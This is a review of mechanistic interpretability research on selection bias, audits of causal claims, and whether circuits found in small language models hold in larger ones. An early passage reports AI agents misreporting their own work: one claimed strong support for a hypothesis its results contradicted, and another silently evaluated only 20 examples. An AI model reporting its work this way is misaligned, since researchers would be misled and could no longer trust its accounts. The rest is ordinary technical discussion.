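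The individual cases are more informative about selection. One agent, asked to replicate the circuit for the name task, wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. It may have been repeating the published conclusion from memory. Another agent tested a circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention it. This undisclosed selection made its result look worse, since it reported a correlation of 0.66 and the evaluator got 0.72 on the full set.

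Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited causal claims for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to support the proposed mechanism. In activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant parallel pathway. None of the 10 papers in their main sample had a section stating these assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support, three did so in part, and the two that distinguished such scores from causal support were both critiques of methods.

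Lin and Liu picked this small sample by hand and had one person code it, and they say it can't show how common the problem is. They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would not contain such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

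The largest of these audits, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical example is calling a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour when the experiment shows only that altering them changes the behaviour. Other circuits might produce the same behaviour, as they do in GPT-2. Such wording makes a network look as if it has one definite mechanism.

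The team calls this a pilot study and attributes the result to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Language models did much of the labelling, and the result depends on how one interprets common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without making a causal claim.

### Making the missing results visible

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep checking a paper after publication. They want a shared platform for negative results, replications, critiques and partial findings that don't amount to a paper, much of which is now scattered across forums and private messages. Guidelines would be based on what proved useful there. One early example of a guideline is to test explanations on random or complete sets of data and report the cases where they fail.

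Lan and colleagues' main example is the dispute over how networks multiply permutations. Both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review, and Lan and colleagues say that a third paper later found each to be partly right. Ordinary publication eventually resolved the dispute, but only because other researchers thought it was worth another paper. A platform could expose such problems sooner. It would still depend on volunteers, though, and people whose projects failed have little reason to write them up, so its negative results would also be a selected sample. Lan and colleagues accept that the platform would be much less useful without active participation.

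To estimate how often networks learn algorithms, researchers would have to draw tasks at random and commit to publishing every result. The closest work so far is the search by Shilov and colleagues over ten million prompts, where nobody picked the tasks. But the search looked for small groups of neurons, which can implement a heuristic as easily as an algorithm.

Even a small random sample of tasks would help. If researchers drew 30 tasks and found clean algorithms in 6 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 8 to 39 per cent. That range is wide, but it would exclude the two thirds in the worked example. The researchers would have to define a clean algorithm before looking inside the network, and count unexplained tasks separately from messy ones.

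## Whether findings on small models hold for large ones

Drawing tasks at random would remove one source of bias but leave the choice of models. Most circuit studies use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, as Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. Whether such findings hold for larger models depends on what one expects to carry over. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, there are at least four possibilities:

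| What might carry over | What it would mean for addition |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | The larger model also adds correctly |
| The abstract procedure | It also adds by combining angles |
| The kind of component | It also has MLP neurons that each write to one circle |
| The exact circuit | The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the work |

Matching two models neuron by neuron is almost impossible, since even two copies of one model trained from different random weights will have their neurons in a different order. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can match: function (they do the same job), position (they sit at a similar depth), development (they form at a similar point in training), relation (they connect to other parts in the same way) and configuration (their weights or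 activations have a similar geometry). Trott considers only the match in function strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing.

Trott compared the development and position of attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads developed similarly at every size, forming after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 per cent of the variance. Their position was less consistent, and even among the smallest models, some runs formed the heads in layer 3 and others in layer 4.

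Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier, and their training curves were more alike. The curves had correlations of 0.99 within a model size and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is better evidence than the correlations. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that the heads affect the models' predictions in the same way.

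### Early tests of scale

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, summarises their evidence as mixed: the standard techniques worked on the large model, but the team only partly understood what the components they identified represent. Researchers need that understanding to tell a heuristic from an algorithm, so locating a circuit in a large model is not enough.

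In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found similar algorithms at different sizes and stages of training, even when the heads carrying them out changed. In the table's terms, the procedure carried over but the exact circuit did not. This is encouraging for research on small models, though even the largest model in the study was small.

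### One task in three models of the same size

Models differ in more than size. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 small MLPs in each layer, and it uses eight of them for each token. Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that caused by doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

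One of the tasks was completing a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Those that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Those that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

All three models gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on more than 99 per cent of prompts. They also had the same kinds of attention head, but removing these heads had very different effects across the models. A researcher who had studied only Pythia would have concluded that the previous-token heads were central, but removing those heads from OLMoE helps.

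However, the models are more alike than these figures suggest, because the heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three. Removing them from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the correct name's average margin from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu ran four tasks on the three models and concluded that no two of the twelve combinations share the same most important kind of head with the same size of effect. This is a strict definition of similarity, and one pair nearly meets it. When the models had to recall which of two people lives in which city, removing the previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, lowering their scores by 32 and 38 points. Xu also had only one training run of each model. Since repeated circuit searches on a single model give different circuits, it would help to know how much these results vary between training runs of the same model.

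### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh argues that it does. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value weights. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one, and counted how many heads had to be removed to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage:

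| Model | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The facts are those that every model in the family knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight heads where its table gives one. Pythia-160M could not continue repeated sequences in the first place.)

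The two families differ greatly, and size has no consistent effect within either. However, the number of heads is a doubtful measure of how spread out a circuit is, because larger models have more heads. Pythia-160M has 144 and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024. For facts, the share of heads that had to be removed was 94 per cent in the smallest Pythia model, 13 per cent in the middle one and 9 per cent in the largest. By that measure, Pythia's circuits became more concentrated as the models grew.

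Grouped-query attention may also not explain the difference between the families. They differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and Venkatesh says that only a matched pair of models could isolate the effect of attention. Removing a shared set of keys and values also disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 query heads and 4 shared sets, one removal can therefore affect seven heads, compared with one in Pythia.

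Another problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the head that matters most for both names and facts is in the first attention layer, which all later layers depend on. Xu found that removing five random heads from the first layer of OLMo lowered its accuracy at continuing lists, such as days of the week, by an average of 57.5 points. Heads this early may do basic processing that almost any task needs. Venkatesh's control removals came from other layers, so they can't rule this out. This problem doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-0.5B on the name task, where the critical head is in the last layer.

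If the concentration is real, it makes circuits in many current models easier to locate but not more algorithmic, because a single head can carry information that a hundred heuristics in the MLPs then use.

### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Shao and colleagues tested whether a small model's circuit can predict which components matter in a larger one. They first gave each attention head and MLP in the small model an importance score. They then learned a matrix W that converts the list of scores s into predicted scores for the larger model:

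predicted scores = sW

A function that squeezes each predicted score into the range from 0 to 1 turns it into a weight, m. The team ran the larger model with every component's activation set to

m × (activation on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (activation on an altered prompt)

and adjusted W until the output matched the model's normal output, with a penalty for keeping too many components. To test a new task, they trained W on the other five tasks and applied it to the small model's scores for the new one.

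They scored each predicted circuit by its average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and compared it with a circuit found by searching the larger model directly. The results for multiple-choice questions, using the best version of W for each pair, were:

| Models | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Share recovered | Share recovered above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
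| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the share recovered without subtracting a random matrix's score of about 0.25. The last column subtracts this baseline from both scores, which makes the Qwen results look much weaker.

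The team concludes that transfer works best over small gaps within a family. The Llama figures support this less clearly than they seem to. The predicted circuits scored about the same for all three pairs, from 0.46 to 0.51. The share recovered fell because the direct search did more than twice as well on the 8B model as on the 3B model. An apparently perfect transfer can therefore result from a failed direct search.

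Part of the success also comes from the matrix W, which the team trains on the larger model itself. When they scrambled the small model's scores, the result for multiple-choice questions fell from 0.48 to 0.27, close to chance, but for easy school science questions it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40. This suggests that the small model's circuit is informative for some tasks, while for others W mostly picks out components that are useful for everything. Neither result shows that matching components compute the same thing.

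### The counting curve in open models

Anthropic's study of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model stores the number of characters since the last newline along a curve. Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's activations, but they can look for the same curve in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several families:

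| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly (%) | Best probe for the count (R²) | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |

In the stronger models, the average activations for each count lie along a smooth curve, and individual SAE features cover short ranges of the count, as in Haiku. Size alone doesn't explain which models can predict line breaks. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7 per cent correctly, far below the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more, including how much formatted text it contains.

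Probes read the count slightly better from the smaller Pythia model than from the larger one, yet the smaller model predicted little more than half as many line breaks correctly. It may lack a good way to compare the count with the line's width. The probes didn't test for this.

The representation has the same general form in the seven open models as in Haiku, but its position in the network and exact shape differ. A good estimate of the count is present within Haiku's first two layers, but none of the open models had its best probe that early. Three dimensions captured 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the averages for every open model except GPT-2, while six were needed to capture 95 per cent for Haiku. Probes also recovered the count less accurately from the open models than from Haiku, where one reached an R² of 0.985.

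Probes can't show whether the open models use the curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by removing the three directions that hold the curve in layer 5. The model's line breaks became much less accurate, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

They also trained the model to make the curve more regular, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the right answers. But when they copied only the more regular curve into the original model, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. So the training must also have changed something outside the three directions, and the curve explains only part of how Llama breaks lines.

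The best evidence that a whole procedure carries over from small models to large ones comes from a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B Instruct follows length instructions, such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They found three attention heads in layer 18 that read the target length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches the target length.

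The heads also work when the prompt never states a length. In one test, the model read two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and predicted where a third would end. Replacing the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters made the model predict that the third would end at about the shorter length. The target length and the current position lie on two curves that line up when the string reaches its target length, as in Haiku. The same heads help the model finish quoted tweets and lay out text tables.

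This is a match in function and configuration between models from two developers. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study and knew what to look for. The evidence that the curves line up is observational, but the replacement experiment shows that the model uses the stored lengths.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar searched two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found simple curves where the model could work out the quantity from the current token. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear order, so character counting may have been an unusually favourable case.

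### Similar patterns that do different work

A pattern can recur in many models without being useful in all of them. *Convergent Evolution* reports that the vectors for numbers have waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has these waves. In the paper's tests, a linear probe trained to read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) from a transformer's vectors scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same data and had a stronger wave at period 10.

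An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model places each number from 0 to 99 on a line at

(last digit) + B × (tens digit)

If B is 0.01, then 3, 13 and 23 all lie close to 3, and a probe can easily read the last digit. If B is 3, then 13 lies at 6, the same position as the number 6, so a probe can't tell their last digits apart. The average positions for the last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the waves that repeat every ten numbers have the same total strength.

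Models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters all passed the more demanding test, with probes identifying remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This finding extends to larger models than any other in this section, but it concerns how models represent numbers, not how they add them.

Comparisons between models of different sizes can also mistake an effect of the method for an effect of size. Researchers have mostly studied GPT-2 through its heads and neurons, and Haiku through sparse features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied Anthropic's feature method to GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Some of the features were much narrower. One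 had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another could promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. The researchers had selected features using only the 1711 prompt, which probably explains some of this. If they had applied the feature method only to a larger model, they could easily have concluded that larger models rely on more special cases.

### The distance to the strongest models

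Apart from Chinchilla, the largest models of known size with circuit-level evidence in this account are Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 70B gave results similar to those in the 8B model. This account also includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are about two years newer and far more capable. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods are hard to scale to frontier models.

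Newer designs add difficulties unrelated to size. Barez and colleagues point out that many modern models are mixtures of experts. Patching an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the patched information or because different experts processed it. Even OLMoE, which activates eight of its 64 experts, has about 4.4 billion possible combinations in each layer, and some models have 256 experts or more.

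Nearly every circuit in this literature explains how a model chooses one token, but the strongest models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They can add numbers step by step or run a program to do it. Even if such a model had the same circuit for adding in one step as a small model, that circuit could explain little of how it reaches its answer.

### More general procedures or more special cases?

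One argument is that larger models should learn more general procedures. They usually train on more text and have to handle more kinds of task, so a procedure that serves many tasks is more useful than a separate rule for each. The opposing argument is that a larger model has more capacity, so training can leave in place special cases that a smaller model would have to compress into a general rule.

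The countdown heads support the first argument, since one small set of heads serves many tasks in a 70B model. But Llama 3.1 8B also uses the same addition neurons for numbers, months and hours, so smaller models can reuse components too. Results from Tigges and colleagues suggest that algorithms change little with model size, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. If so, increasing size within that range didn't replace special cases with more general algorithms on the tasks they studied.

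Researchers who tested the limits of these procedures found them less than fully general. The 70B model writes sentences of up to ten words at almost exactly the right length, but for a target of 24 words the median error is nearly four words. When Todd and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about months with sums of up to 96, it was right only 36 per cent of the time. Training on sums of up to 24 raised this to 72 per cent, with the largest gains within the training range and in the twelve sums just above it. Much larger models from 2025 still make systematic errors when adding very long numbers.

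The second argument is clearly right about facts. Of the 493 facts that Venkatesh tested, Pythia-160M got 91 right, Pythia-1.4B got 265 and Pythia-6.9B got 357. No general rule yields the capital of France, so a model that gets more facts right has to store more special cases.

The evidence that a network with room for special cases will keep them is weaker for tasks that have a general rule. The small network that learned modular addition had room to memorise its training pairs, but under weight decay it ended up with a general procedure. Room for special cases is therefore not enough to predict that a network will keep them. A large number of heads in a circuit doesn't show that it uses separate rules either, because the extra heads may be backup copies of one procedure.

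Both arguments could hold in one model, with general procedures for common, rule-governed tasks and special cases for rare ones. To tell them apart, researchers could train models of several sizes on identical data that leaves out a range of inputs, such as all lines between 80 and 100 characters wide. If larger models learn more general procedures, they should also outperform smaller ones on the missing widths. If they mainly store more cases, they should outperform smaller ones mainly on the widths they were trained on. Researchers would also need several training runs at each size, since with only one they couldn't tell whether a difference comes from size or from the random starting weights.
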